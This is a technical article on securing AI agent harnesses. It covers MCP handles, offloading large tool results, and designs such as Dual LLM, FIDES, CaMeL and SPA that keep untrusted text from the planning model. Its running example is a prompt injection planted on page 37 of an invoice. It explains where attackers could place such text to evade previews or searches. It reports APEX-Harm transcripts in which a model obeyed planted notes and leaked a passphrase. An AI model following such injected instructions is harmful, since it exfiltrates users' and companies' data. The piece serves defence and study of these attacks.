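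In SEP-2567, the proposal for the change, Alexander argues that nobody could tell what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, so a basket tied to the session was lost before the model could add a second item. Most desktop applications opened one at launch, so every conversation in the window shared a basket. Few applications resumed a session after a restart. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a security risk that instructions from one conversation could influence another through shared state.

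A session also allowed only one of each resource. Alexander imagines an agent that uses several helpers to research products, where the helpers should share a basket but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if they use separate sessions, they fill separate baskets. With handles, the main agent creates one basket and passes its handle to every helper, and each helper opens its own browser.

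The other reasons concern overhead. A session could change the list of tools a server offered, so applications had to fetch the list again for every session. An agent with many helpers had to fetch it for each helper from each server. A session also tied an application to the machine that had opened the session, unless all the server's machines shared a store of sessions. Without sessions, any of the server's machines can answer any request.

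The change breaks some existing servers, though apparently few. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. The survey found that 90% did not refer to session IDs in their own code, and 2.5% used them to store application data.

### Objections to visible handles

The old session ID was sent in a header, while the new handle is in the model's context and in everything copied from it. Alexander expects handles to appear in chat logs, in instructions to helper agents and on other people's screens. Model Context Protocol writes that a handle should be "a name, not a capability", meaning that having the handle should not by itself grant access. The proposal compares handles to the ID of a Google document, which appears in browser histories without harm because Google checks the reader's account.

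A server without a login can check only the handle, so the handle is a bearer token. Alexander compares it to a password-reset link, or to a link that opens a document for anyone who has it. The server should make the handle expire after a limited time, because anyone who obtains it has access until then.

Security companies objected before and after the release. In *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, written for the security company Backslash, Pik (2026) lists portable handles among the new risks and argues that network monitoring tools won't detect the attacks. The news site Forkast reports that researchers at the network company Akamai warned that predictable handles could let an attacker take over another customer's workflow, read another agent's data, or trigger actions in another customer's account.

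Alexander replies that the old IDs were no safer. For example, MCP's standard library for Python looked up a session by its ID alone and did not check that the caller had opened it, so a stolen ID worked for any other logged-in user. Descope compared the old security advice with the new and found that the rule about combined keys survived almost word for word. In the old version, the key was `<user_id>:<session_id>`.

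The change makes this flaw easier to introduce, though Alexander is right that it isn't a new kind of flaw. Descope notes that the transport layer previously created the identifier, but now each server's developer does. Some developers will choose sequential numbers. The protocol can't detect this because it treats a handle as an ordinary string. Most of its advice on handles is optional, and none of these sources measures how many servers follow it.

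MCP's guidance also conflicts on sharing. Alexander sees it as an advantage that a user can give a basket's handle to a colleague. But a server that follows the security guidance, storing baskets under `<user_id>:<handle>` and rejecting everyone else, will refuse the colleague. To allow sharing safely, the server needs a list of who may use each basket, as Google keeps for documents.

The removal of sessions also affected tools that list objects. These tools help a model that has lost a handle, but they need a way to identify whose objects to return. MCP's extension for long-running tasks dropped its listing function because it "can’t be scoped safely without sessions", according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that verifies the user's login can still list that user's objects.

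### How models get identifiers wrong

A long handle protects only against guessing, and the model has to copy it exactly. A model writes text in pieces of a few characters and can get any of them wrong. As an illustration, if a UUID takes 20 pieces and the model gets one piece in 10,000 wrong, it would miscopy one UUID in 500. Over a task with 50 such copies, the chance of at least one error would be about 10%.

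Developers report that models invent identifiers, but they offer little evidence. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) advises developers to leave technical identifiers out of tool results where possible. It says that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counted from zero, made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks because it invented fewer values. Anthropic gives no figures.

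*Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (Bhayani, 2026) describes the same effect and suggests a cause. A model that has to fill in a UUID may produce a string that looks like one but matches no record. This seems most likely when the real UUID is no longer in the context.

Alexander is more optimistic, saying that models routinely carry file paths, web addresses and UUIDs from call to call, and that current ones do so reliably. The proposal includes no measurements either. Both accounts may be accurate, since Anthropic was describing models from 2025 and retrieval tasks, where the model has to pick the right record among many. That is harder than carrying one basket's handle from one call to the next.

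Alexander considers *compaction* the harder case. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces its older parts with a summary, and if the summary omits the handle, the model can't reach the object. The harness should preserve live handles when it summarises. The server can help by stating in the tool's description how long an object lasts, and by returning specific errors. If the model reads that a basket has expired, it can create another, whereas "invalid argument" tends to make it retry the same string.

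Anthropic also describes a way to show identifiers only when the model needs them. A tool can accept an argument that selects a "concise" or "detailed" response. In an example from the messaging service Slack, the detailed response includes the channel, user and thread IDs and uses 206 *tokens*, the units in which models process text. The concise response contains only the messages and uses 72. A model that only has to summarise a discussion doesn't need the IDs, and it can't leak or miscopy them if it doesn't receive them.

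### Short numbers with a private table

A short index is easy to copy and a random handle is hard to guess. A developer can have both by showing the model the index and keeping the handle in a table outside the context:

```
Model receives     doc_1  contract, PDF, 12 pages
                   doc_2  payroll, spreadsheet
                   doc_3  invoice, PDF, 60 pages
Private table      (conversation 7c1e, doc_3) = h_9f2c...EXAMPLE
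Model writes       send_mail(file="doc_3", ...)
Server receives    h_9f2c...EXAMPLE, with employee 1842's login
Server checks      May employee 1842 send this file to this recipient?
```

Operating systems have long worked this way. A Unix program refers to an open file by a small number such as 3, and the system looks the number up in a table that belongs to that program, so the same number can refer to a different file in another program.

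The index gives the provider no employee number, path or reusable handle. If it leaks, an outsider can't use it, because the harness identifies the conversation from its own records and never from the model. An attacker can guess that `doc_1` exists, but an instruction in the PDF can reach only files that this conversation has already opened or listed. With row numbers, the same instruction could make the model try every record in the company. The server still has to check the handle it receives.

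The descriptions beside the indices matter as much as the indices, because a bare list of `doc_1` to `doc_40` would probably confuse models, as typed placeholders did in SlotGuard's tests. The developer has to decide how much each description should disclose, since a description like "payroll, spreadsheet" also reveals information to the provider.

Since MCP no longer has sessions, a server can keep this table only if each request identifies the conversation. The simplest place for the table is the harness. A server used through ChatGPT could instead find the right table using the anonymised conversation identifier that ChatGPT attaches to each tool call, together with the user ID from the login token. The server could also give the model one long handle for the whole table, so that the model has only one difficult string to copy.

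Indices are harder than handles to pass between agents. If the main agent tells a helper to read `doc_3` and the helper has its own table, the helper may open a different file or none. The harness has to either translate the index when it passes on the message or give both agents the same table, though a shared table lets the helper open every file in it. The harness should also never reuse a number within a conversation, because an old message may still refer to the earlier file.

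A miscopied index, like a miscopied pseudonym, can match another valid entry, whereas a miscopied 128-bit handle almost certainly matches nothing. If the model writes `doc_2` instead of `doc_3`, the approver receives the payroll file unless the server's rules forbid it. A tool can catch many of these errors by requiring both the index and the description and rejecting the call if they don't match. This check doesn't catch a deliberate swap, because a model that obeys the line on page 37 will supply the payroll file's description.

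## Storing large tool results outside the context

The index `doc_3` lets the model refer to the invoice, but once the assistant opens the file, all 60 pages enter the context and stay there. The harness can instead save them as an *artifact*, a file or large tool result stored outside the context, and give the model a reference to it. Developers call this *offloading* and do it mainly to save space and money, so it may not protect anything.

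### Space, accuracy and cost

Every model has a *context window*, the largest input it can process in one call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which one run of a test suite could add 30,000 tokens to the context. After its developers moved outputs longer than 8,000 characters to files, a typical session lasted 30 to 40 turns before the window overflowed, up from 15 to 20.

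Models also reason less well over long inputs, even when those inputs fit in the context window. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which large tool responses reduced the performance of leading models by 7% to 91%.

Large tool results are expensive because the harness sends them again on later calls. Suppose the invoice takes 40,000 tokens and the harness resends it on 20 later calls. That adds 800,000 input tokens, while a 500-token preview would add 10,000. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens for a similar calculation. At that price, resending the invoice costs $8 and resending the preview costs 10 cents. Many providers charge less for text they have cached from an earlier call, which narrows the gap, but cached text still takes up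 room in the context window.

The saving shrinks when the model reads the artifact. If 15 calls remain, reading two pages of the invoice (about 1,300 tokens) adds about 20,000 tokens in total, and reading the whole file adds 600,000.

If a harness shortens the result and discards the rest, it may lose details the task will need, because nobody knows at that point which ones those are. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses in the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise them. They explained in the prompt that later questions would only be about whether a given address was in the list. In three runs of 200 questions, the model using the summary was wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, it was wrong 2% of the time. A long list of arbitrary strings is about the hardest thing to summarise, so most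 conversations will lose less. If the harness had stored the list in a file, an ordinary text search would have answered every question correctly.

### Passing a pointer from tool to tool

Labate and colleagues keep large values out of the context by putting a wrapper around every tool. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The model calls the wrapped tool. Each argument is either an ordinary value or a pointer, which is a path in a temporary memory that lasts for the run.
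2. The wrapper looks for pointers among the arguments and replaces each with the stored value.
3. It runs the original tool, unchanged, on the real values.
4. If the output is large, the wrapper stores it under a new path made of the tool's name and a unique identifier. If the output has several named parts, it stores each under its own extension of the path.
5. It returns the path to the model, with a sentence explaining how to use it as an argument.
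6. When the user needs the result itself, the model calls a special tool that fetches it from memory.

For the invoice, with a tool that extracts text and another that looks for payment details, the calls might look like this:

```
Model writes       extract_text(file="doc_3")
Wrapper returns    Stored at extract_text-51d0-EXAMPLE. Pass this path
                   as an argument when you need the result.
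Model writes       find_payment_details(text="extract_text-51d0-EXAMPLE")
Wrapper runs       find_payment_details(text=<all 60 pages>)
```

The researchers tried the method on a chemistry task with Llama 4 Maverick. One tool computes a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers that describes a molecule, and another uses the grid to find similar molecules. Without pointers, the agent failed every time because the grid's 2,097,152 numbers would have taken an estimated 20.8 million tokens. With pointers, it completed the task, using an average of 1,234 tokens and 34 seconds over 50 runs.

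In another experiment, the agent extracted the ingredients from a chemical safety sheet, a PDF short enough to fit in the context. Over 50 runs, pointers reduced average token use from 6,411 to 842 and average time from 43 seconds to 11.

These token counts are probably incomplete. In the paper's log of a sample run on the chemistry task, the four recorded model calls processed a total of 9,665 tokens, nearly eight times the reported average. If the averages exclude text that recurs in every call, such as tool descriptions, the real saving on the safety sheet is less than the sevenfold reduction the paper claims, because both methods must process that text. The paper reports no error rates for either task.

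The method works best when the model doesn't need the content to make any decisions. It can't show the model part of a stored value, and Labate and colleagues leave this feature to future work.

### What the model receives in place of the file

Most designs in use show the model a sample or description of the artifact and let it ask for more. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) gives a compact definition of one. For a command's output *y* and a display limit *B*, the model receives

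view(*y*) = *y*, if |*y*| ≤ *B*;
view(*y*) = head(*y*) ∥ notice ∥ tail(*y*), otherwise,

where head and tail are the beginning and end of the output, and the notice gives its full size and the path of the saved copy.

*Context Offloader* in Strands Agents, a library for building agents, keeps only the first 1,000 tokens and a reference in the context when a tool result exceeds 2,500 tokens. The model can then use a retrieval tool to search the stored result for a pattern, read a range of lines or, as a last resort, load everything. A search returns five lines around each match by default. *Tool Result Offloading* in deepset's Haystack, another such library, leaves a file path, the result's size and its first 200 characters in the context. The developer has to supply a tool for reading the file.

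Vectara's *Tool-output offloading* gives the model an identifier, the result's size, its number of lines and its "shape" (for instance, 500 rows with six fields each), but none of its text. The model can then read line ranges, search for patterns or query structured data. Each read requires an additional model call, so Vectara advises developers to keep a result in the context if it is short and the agent uses it on most turns.

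A harness can show the model only a sample of the rows in a database result. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* describes an agent for road-traffic data whose harness shows the model a few rows and the total row count. The harness keeps the full result in its own memory, and the application draws the user's table from it. Google warns that the model may repeat the query to look for the missing rows unless its instructions explain the sampling.

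MCP has a standard format for such a reference, the *resource link*. A tool can return a link with the file's address, name, description, type and size, and the client can request the contents separately. Frees (2025), in *Extending ResourceLink*, argues that the model also needs to see part of the result. Leading systems that translate questions into database queries get 15% to 20% wrong, and a model can't detect these errors if it sees none of the result. Frees proposes returning the link with a preview of 10 to 100 rows, while the application fetches the complete data over a separate connection that requires the user's login.

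Frees proposes this design but reports no tests of it. Part of the design is out of date because servers would announce the feature in MCP's opening handshake, which the July revision removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

### Where the planted line goes

The documentation for these designs describes them as ways to save context, not as defences. Their effect on an attack depends on where the attacker's text is. If the invoice's 40,000 tokens are spread evenly across its pages, page 37 begins about 24,000 tokens into the file, far beyond any preview.

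| Design | How the line on page 37 could reach the model | Where the attacker could write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Labate and colleagues | A tool's output repeats it, and the model fetches that output | Text that the tool is likely to extract |
| *Knowledge Graphs as Files* | A later search or read returns it | The first or last lines |
| Strands Agents | A search, line range or full read returns it | The first 1,000 tokens |
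| deepset | The developer's reading tool returns it | The first 200 characters, or the file's name |
| Vectara | A read or search returns it | Beside words the model will search for |
| Google, with one page per row | Page 37 is in the sample | The first rows |
| MCP resource link | The host adds the file's contents to the context | The file's name, if the server copies it |

The right-hand column matters more because the attacker chooses where to write, and moving the line to the top of page 1 defeats every preview. An attacker can also write in the file's name, which is easy to overlook. When Haystack offloads an attached file, it includes the original name in the reference, and the supplier chose that name. A harness can avoid this by naming artifacts itself.

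An attacker can also manipulate search results. An assistant that has to check the bank details will probably search for "account". If the attacker places the instruction within five lines of that word, Strands returns both by default.

These systems offload results by size, so a three-line e-mail containing an injected instruction goes straight into the context. Haystack lets a developer offload every result of a chosen tool regardless of length, but it always leaves error messages in the context so that the model can see what went wrong. If the assistant fetches a page from a web server that an attacker controls, and the tool reports the server's reply as an error, the attacker's text can still enter the context.

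Passing a pointer directly between tools gives better protection. In the invoice example, the model that chooses the tools never reads the 60 pages, so the line on page 37 can't influence its choice, and the provider doesn't receive the pages through that model's context. This protection ends once any of the text enters that context. In the paper's sample run, the final output enters it as a tool result, and the agent repeats it in its answer. If `find_payment_details` uses a language model, that model reads page 37 and may copy the instruction into its output.

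The wrapper replaces pointers with the stored text in any argument of any tool, so it can also send out text that it hides from the model. If instructions in a different e-mail cause the model to send `extract_text-51d0-EXAMPLE` to an outside address, the wrapper inserts all 60 pages. It needs the same limits on arguments and destinations as a harness that resolves pseudonyms.

### Reading a stored injection back

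An instruction in an artifact remains there until the store deletes the file. It may have no effect on Monday, when the assistant only forwards the invoice, but enter the context on Thursday, when employee 1842 asks about the payment terms and the model opens the file. By then, the invoice may look like one of the assistant's own working files.

*APEX-Harm* (2026), a study of agents in shared workspaces, includes a transcript of this kind of failure. GLM 5.3 Flash read a note planted among a project's files, which said the model must record the project's passphrase in a shared folder before starting its analysis. The model treated this as a requirement of the task and wrote the passphrase there. The transcript doesn't show how often this happens.

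*Bad Memory* (2026) studies instructions that are already in an agent's memory files, including those the harness loads at the start of each session. Agents treat these files as if the user had written them. That is reasonable unless an earlier injection made the agent write to one, or the user copied a configuration from a public forum. A harness should therefore never save a tool result in a directory whose files it loads as instructions.

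In *MEMEX(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to move parts of its history into an archive and retrieve them word for word. They tested it on simulated household tasks, modified so that the agent could list its surroundings only once and had to rely on the archive afterwards. Training raised the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6% and reduced the peak size of the working context from 16,934 tokens to 9,634. As the model got better at using the archive, it also read from it more often, going from about one read per task to six or seven.

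Both versions of the agent had the archive, so the gain comes from learning to use it and doesn't show that archiving beats keeping the text in the context. The rise in reads is more relevant to security, because a planted line that an untrained agent would have left in storage has several more chances to return to the context, exactly as the attacker wrote it.

### What the store must enforce

Storing tool results outside the context creates a new copy of the company's data. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that moving output from the prompt to a file may reduce its exposure on later turns, but the file needs its own permissions and deletion policy.

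**Separating users and runs.** By default, all runs of a Haystack agent share one store. For a server with several users, deepset recommends a separate directory for each session. But its sample reading tool opens the parent directory, `tool_results`, so a developer who combined the two examples could give one employee's agent access to another's files, if the agent knew or guessed their paths. The total shown with a preview can also reveal something about records the user may not see, so Frees requires it to count only those the user may see.

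Haystack rejects a storage key that would lead outside the store's directory. deepset documents this check for writes, but the sample reading tool takes a complete path from the model. A developer should make sure that the check also applies to reads, after resolving shortcuts such as `..` and symbolic links. If the agent reads artifacts through a shell, as Strands suggests for local files, the store can't check the paths, so the sandbox has to enforce the limit.

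**Expiry and deletion.** A model refining a database query may produce dozens of results that the user never hears about, so Frees gives each an expiry time and lets the user keep the useful ones. Strands deletes an artifact after it goes unused for 20 cycles of the agent loop, and Vectara deletes artifacts when the session ends. The context may still contain a reference to a deleted result, so the store needs to return a specific error, as a server does for an expired handle. In another *APEX-Harm* transcript, the same model couldn't open a contract, read an additional instruction file instead and continued with the attacker's procedure.

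Each stored result should have a label identifying its source. The invoice's record, for example, should show that it came from `accounts@supplier.example`, outside the company. The file names in Haystack and the paths in Labate and colleagues' work identify only the tool that produced the result, which isn't enough because a mailbox search can return messages from both colleagues and strangers. The harness can use the source label to apply stricter rules once the model has read outside material. Anything derived from the file, including extracts and summaries, has to carry the same label.

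An agent with a shell could follow an instruction to change the account number in the stored invoice, and later tools would use the altered file. Jarmak recommends keeping a fingerprint of each artifact, such as a hash of its contents, to detect such changes. The harness must store the fingerprint where the agent can't write, or the agent could replace both the file and its fingerprint. Frees suggests comparing the current number of records with the number in the preview. This detects some changes in a live database, but not an edited account number.

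A server may also store the query and rerun it whenever someone opens the link. The result is then more current, but employee 1842 could approve one set of figures and send another.

**A harness should report failed writes.** If Haystack can't save a result, it leaves the result in the context, logs a warning and continues. It does the same with an image or file if the store accepts only text. This fallback is sensible when the goal is to save money, because the agent can still finish. But if the developer is relying on the store to keep the result from the model, the fallback exposes it, and only the log records that this happened. A harness built for security should stop the task or return an error without the content. It must never issue a reference to an artifact it failed to save.

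The model shouldn't decide which tool outputs to move to storage, because it can choose only after reading them. By then, the provider has received the text, and any instruction in it could already have influenced the model. Jarmak reports that developers at the software company Hightouch had better results when the model chose which outputs to move than when fixed rules did, so this may still be a good way to save context.

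### When the missing text was the evidence

Keeping text from the model can also cause the mistake the company is trying to avoid. Suppose page 1 of the invoice gives an account number and page 52 states that the supplier will never change its bank details by e-mail. A model that has seen only the first 1,000 tokens has no reason to search for that statement. According to Strands, the agent may miss an answer deep in a large result. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by putting ordinary terms on the first page and an extra charge on page 44.

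Searching helps only if the model knows what to look for. Jarmak lists several ways it can fail: the agent never opens the file, searches for the wrong term, or loads an extract that leaves out the decisive line. A misleading summary can also discourage the agent from looking at all. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, adds a summary to each reference to a large file. Ordinary analysis can produce the summary for structured data and code, but a language model writes it for free text, so what the agent thinks is in the file depends on what that model leaves out. The summarizing model also reads the whole file, so it can obey or repeat the planted line.

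When a decision depends on particular facts, code can look for them without a request from the model. Before the assistant forwards an invoice, the harness could extract every account number and total in the 60 pages, compare them with the supplier's record, and show any conflict beside the preview. This catches only discrepancies someone anticipated.

Jarmak found no strong studies of whether storing tool output in files improves an agent's work, only accounts from Hightouch and from Cursor, whose coding agent also stores output this way. Jarmak recommends the practice because it preserves the original output, and suggests testing that first, for example by resetting the context and checking whether a new run can recover a particular detail.

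An auditor needs that original too. If an approver pays a false account, the company will want to know whether the assistant read page 37 and what was on it. Once the store has deleted the file, a trace log that contains only `art_tool_output_9k2x` won't show either. Jarmak advises recording which parts of an artifact the agent loaded and whether the stored copy was complete. The company also has to keep the text after the session ends, in an archive that is open to investigators but not to the agent.

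## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

An artifact store keeps the invoice out of the context only until the assistant opens the file. The line on page 37 can then reach the *planner*, the model that decides which tools to call, and the planner may follow it. In a stricter design, the planner never sees the file's text. It works with names for pieces of text, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the text.

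The harness replaces untrusted text with a reference because the planner might follow instructions in the text. The reference therefore protects integrity, whereas a pseudonym that hides a private phone number protects confidentiality.

### Two models with a program between them

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic arrangement. The planner receives the user's request and has access to tools. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them, an ordinary program called the controller stores text in variables. If a user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the work goes through these steps:

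1. The planner asks for the latest e-mail and assigns it to `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the e-mail and stores it under that name, without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the e-mail's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
5. The planner writes a reply that contains `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

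The quarantined model may follow an instruction in the e-mail, but it can't call a tool. The planner must not see the quarantined model's summary either, because the summary can repeat an injection and is therefore as dangerous as the e-mail. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, since the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

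Willison calls the solution "pretty bad". It makes the harness more complicated, and the protection is lost if a later feature mistakenly passes untrusted text to the planner. A manipulated summary can also deceive the user, for instance by telling her to copy a block of encoded text into a website. Whatever the user types is treated as trusted, so if employee 1842 pastes a paragraph of the invoice into the chat, the planner reads it.

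It does little about the model provider, which still receives all 60 pages if it runs the quarantined model.

### Labels on every value

The Dual LLM pattern hides all outside text from the planner, including harmless details that would help it, and has no rule for what the planner may do with a variable. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that addresses both problems.

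In FIDES, every value carries a label with two parts. The *integrity label* is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the value. When the harness combines two values *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

If employee 1842 and the supplier may read the invoice, and employee 1842 and the payroll office may read a salary list, only employee 1842 may read a text that draws on both.

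The context has a label too, which combines the labels of everything in it. Whatever the planner writes gets the context's label, because FIDES doesn't try to work out which part of the context influenced which word. In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted e-mail would therefore make every later tool call untrusted. FIDES avoids this by moving a tool result into a variable whenever showing it would make the context's label stricter, meaning less trusted or readable by fewer people. In simplified form, its loop is:

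```
context = instructions and request
label   = trusted
memory  = empty

repeat:
    output = planner(context)
    if output is an answer: return it

    call = output, with the context's label
    args = the call's arguments, with each variable name replaced
           by the stored value and that value's own label
    if the policy forbids the call: tell the planner, and continue

    result = run the tool
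    for each field in result:
        if showing it leaves the context's label unchanged:
            add the field to context
        else:
            x = a new variable name
            memory[x] = the field and its label
            add the name x to context
```

The planner can see a message's trusted date while the message's untrusted text stays in a variable. The planner can pass that variable to another tool without reading the text.

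Two more tools let the planner learn about hidden text. `inspect` puts a variable's content into the context and tightens the context's label to match. `query_llm` sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable, which inherits the labels of the text it came from. The planner can require the answer to follow a fixed schema, such as a Boolean (true or false) or a choice from a list. The software that runs the quarantined model then prevents it from producing anything else.

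FIDES records the answer's type in the answer's label. A Boolean cannot contain an instruction, so a company can allow a sensitive call after the planner has read an untrusted Boolean but forbid it after the planner has read an untrusted string.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the company's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, needs a trusted call with trusted arguments.
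- A call that sends data out may send it only to people who are among the data's permitted readers.

### The invoice in FIDES

Suppose the company's standing instructions give the approver's address, and the planner wants to make sure that it has found an invoice before sending it:

```

Context
 1  Request    Find the supplier's invoice and send it      trusted
               to the approver.
 2  Planner    search_mailbox(query="invoice")              trusted
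 3  Result     file:    doc_3                               trusted
               from:    accounts@supplier.example
               subject: #search_0.subject#
 4  Planner    read_file(file="doc_3")                      trusted
 5  Result     #read_0.text#                                trusted
 6  Planner    query_llm("Is this an invoice?",             trusted
                         #read_0.text#, output=bool)
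 7  Result     #query_0#                                    trusted
 8  Planner    inspect(#query_0#)                           trusted
 9  Result     true                                         untrusted Boolean
10  Planner    send_mail(to="approver@company.example",     untrusted Boolean
                         file="doc_3")
11  Policy     permits or refuses the call
```

In line 3, the company might label the name `doc_3` trusted because the harness created it, and the sender's domain trusted because mail servers can verify it. The subject goes into a variable because the supplier wrote it. In line 5, all 60 pages go into another variable, including page 37, which contains the attacker's instruction.

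The quarantined model reads the pages in line 6 and may follow the attacker's instructions, but it can only return true or false. The planner has to inspect that result to act on it, and from line 9 the context is no longer fully trusted.

At the policy check in line 11, the approver isn't one of the e-mail's permitted readers, because Costa and colleagues infer these from its sender and recipients. Their rule for sending e-mail still allows the disclosure if the call comes from a trusted context, because the user then presumably intended it. Here the context includes an untrusted Boolean, so the company must also have decided to accept untrusted Booleans. The planner would not need this exception if it had skipped lines 6 to 9.

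The planner could also have read all 60 pages by inspecting `#read_0.text#`. It might then follow the instructions on page 37 and try to forward the mailbox. The policy would block that call because the outsider isn't a permitted reader and the call isn't trusted. It would also block sending the invoice to the approver, for the same two reasons.

When the task succeeds, the approver receives the PDF with page 37 still in it. If the approver also uses an assistant, that assistant needs its own protection.

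### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Most researchers in this field test their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. An agent works through 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return, and its code checks whether the agent met the user's goal and whether it met the attacker's.

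Costa and colleagues used an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and names the calls the agent should make. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 as both planner and quarantined model. The table shows successful attacks and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give each environment equal weight.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
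|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks, GPT-4o | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policy checks, GPT-4o | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks, GPT-4o | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks, o1 | not reported | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

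The policy checks alone stop every attack, even in an ordinary agent. The benefit of hiding text in variables is that the agent can complete more tasks under those checks. The paper therefore emphasises that FIDES completes 8 points more than an ordinary agent with the same checks, or 16 points more with o1. But a company that has no protection today would see task completion fall from 84.3% to 50.0% with GPT-4o, and from 84.0% to 60.8% with o1, which is hard to describe as the "modest loss" in the paper's conclusion. Both models are now old, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that a current model would handle variables better.

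The zero depends on which attacks the researchers counted. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers excluded them after reading the records. They excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the call, the policy deliberately allowed the action, or the attacker only changed the text of an answer. In one attack of the last kind, the agent tells the user that a place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES isn't designed to prevent this, although its label would let the harness mark the sentence as untrusted on the screen.

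The researchers also labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a real company has to label its data without knowing which attacks are coming. They left out the fixed schemas because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so the results don't cover the Boolean in line 9.

Many failures happened by design. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right next step depends on text the planner hasn't seen, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES won't schedule a payment once the planner has read the file.

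A planner that can't see untrusted text sometimes guesses. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the hidden description. AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

### Writing the whole program first

FIDES asks the planner for one step at a time, and each new step can depend on what the planner has seen since the last one. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes this dependence. Willison explains that it turns the user's command into steps in a Python-like language, then checks the inputs and outputs of each step. The planner writes the program from the request alone, before any tool has returned anything. For the invoice, the program might be:

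```
mail     = search_mailbox("invoice")
invoice  = read_file(mail.file)
is_bill  = quarantined_model("Is this an invoice?", invoice.text, bool)
approver = lookup_approver(department="purchasing")
if is_bill:
    send_mail(to=approver.address, file=mail.file)
```

An interpreter runs the program and never returns the values to the planner. The program can branch on the quarantined model's answer, so the planner doesn't need to inspect it. The line on page 37 may change `is_bill`, but it can't add a step that forwards the mailbox.

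CaMeL also tracks where each value in the program came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks these records against each tool's policy. This closes a gap in the Dual LLM pattern, which doesn't check a variable's content before the planner uses it. If employee 1842 asks the assistant to reply to the address on the invoice, the attacker's line can make the quarantined model return a different address, and a planner that sees only `$VAR2` will write to it. In CaMeL, the mail tool's policy can require that the address come from the user or from company records. In 2025, Willison added a note to the 2023 article saying that CaMeL addresses a flaw in the original proposal.

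The design has drawbacks. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, point out that the quarantined model can't tell the planner anything when the program meets an unexpected problem. The program must therefore already include a way to handle a mailbox with two invoices, for example. They add that CaMeL asks the user to approve or reject some operations while the program runs, which may tire users out. Willison raised the same worry about approvals in 2023, expecting people to click "OK" as fast as possible. Someone also has to write a correct policy for every tool.

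Neither Costa and colleagues nor Jacob and colleagues ran CaMeL beside their own systems, so their results can't rank it against them.

### Plans for an agent that remembers

A program written before the agent reads anything is safe for one request. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when the agent keeps the results for later requests. For example, a user asks for an invoice on Monday, and the invoice contains a false bank account and a malicious instruction. When the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday, the stored instruction must not reach the planner.

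The SPA system stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The value and label go into a store that the planner can't read. The planner sees only the description, which contains the result's format, the request it came from, why the agent produced it and what it represents. Monday's planner wrote the last two before any tool ran, so they can't contain the supplier's words.

On Tuesday, the system goes through these steps:

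1. The planner reads the new request and the descriptions, and writes a complete plan.
2. A checker follows every value through the plan and works out its label, without running anything.
3. If any tool would receive data that is too confidential or not trusted enough, the checker rejects the whole plan.
4. Otherwise an interpreter runs the plan exactly as written, and a stored value returns with its original label.

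The planner gets no second attempt, because an attacker might be able to exploit the feedback from a rejected plan.

SPA's rules are stricter than FIDES's. If a plan contains the step "if this is an invoice, send it", the decision to send depends on an untrusted answer, so SPA treats everything inside that branch as untrusted, even if the answer is only a Boolean. If a company required trusted input for `send_mail`, SPA would reject this plan. Costa and colleagues considered such tracking too restrictive for FIDES and accepted that an observer might learn something from the sequence of tool calls.

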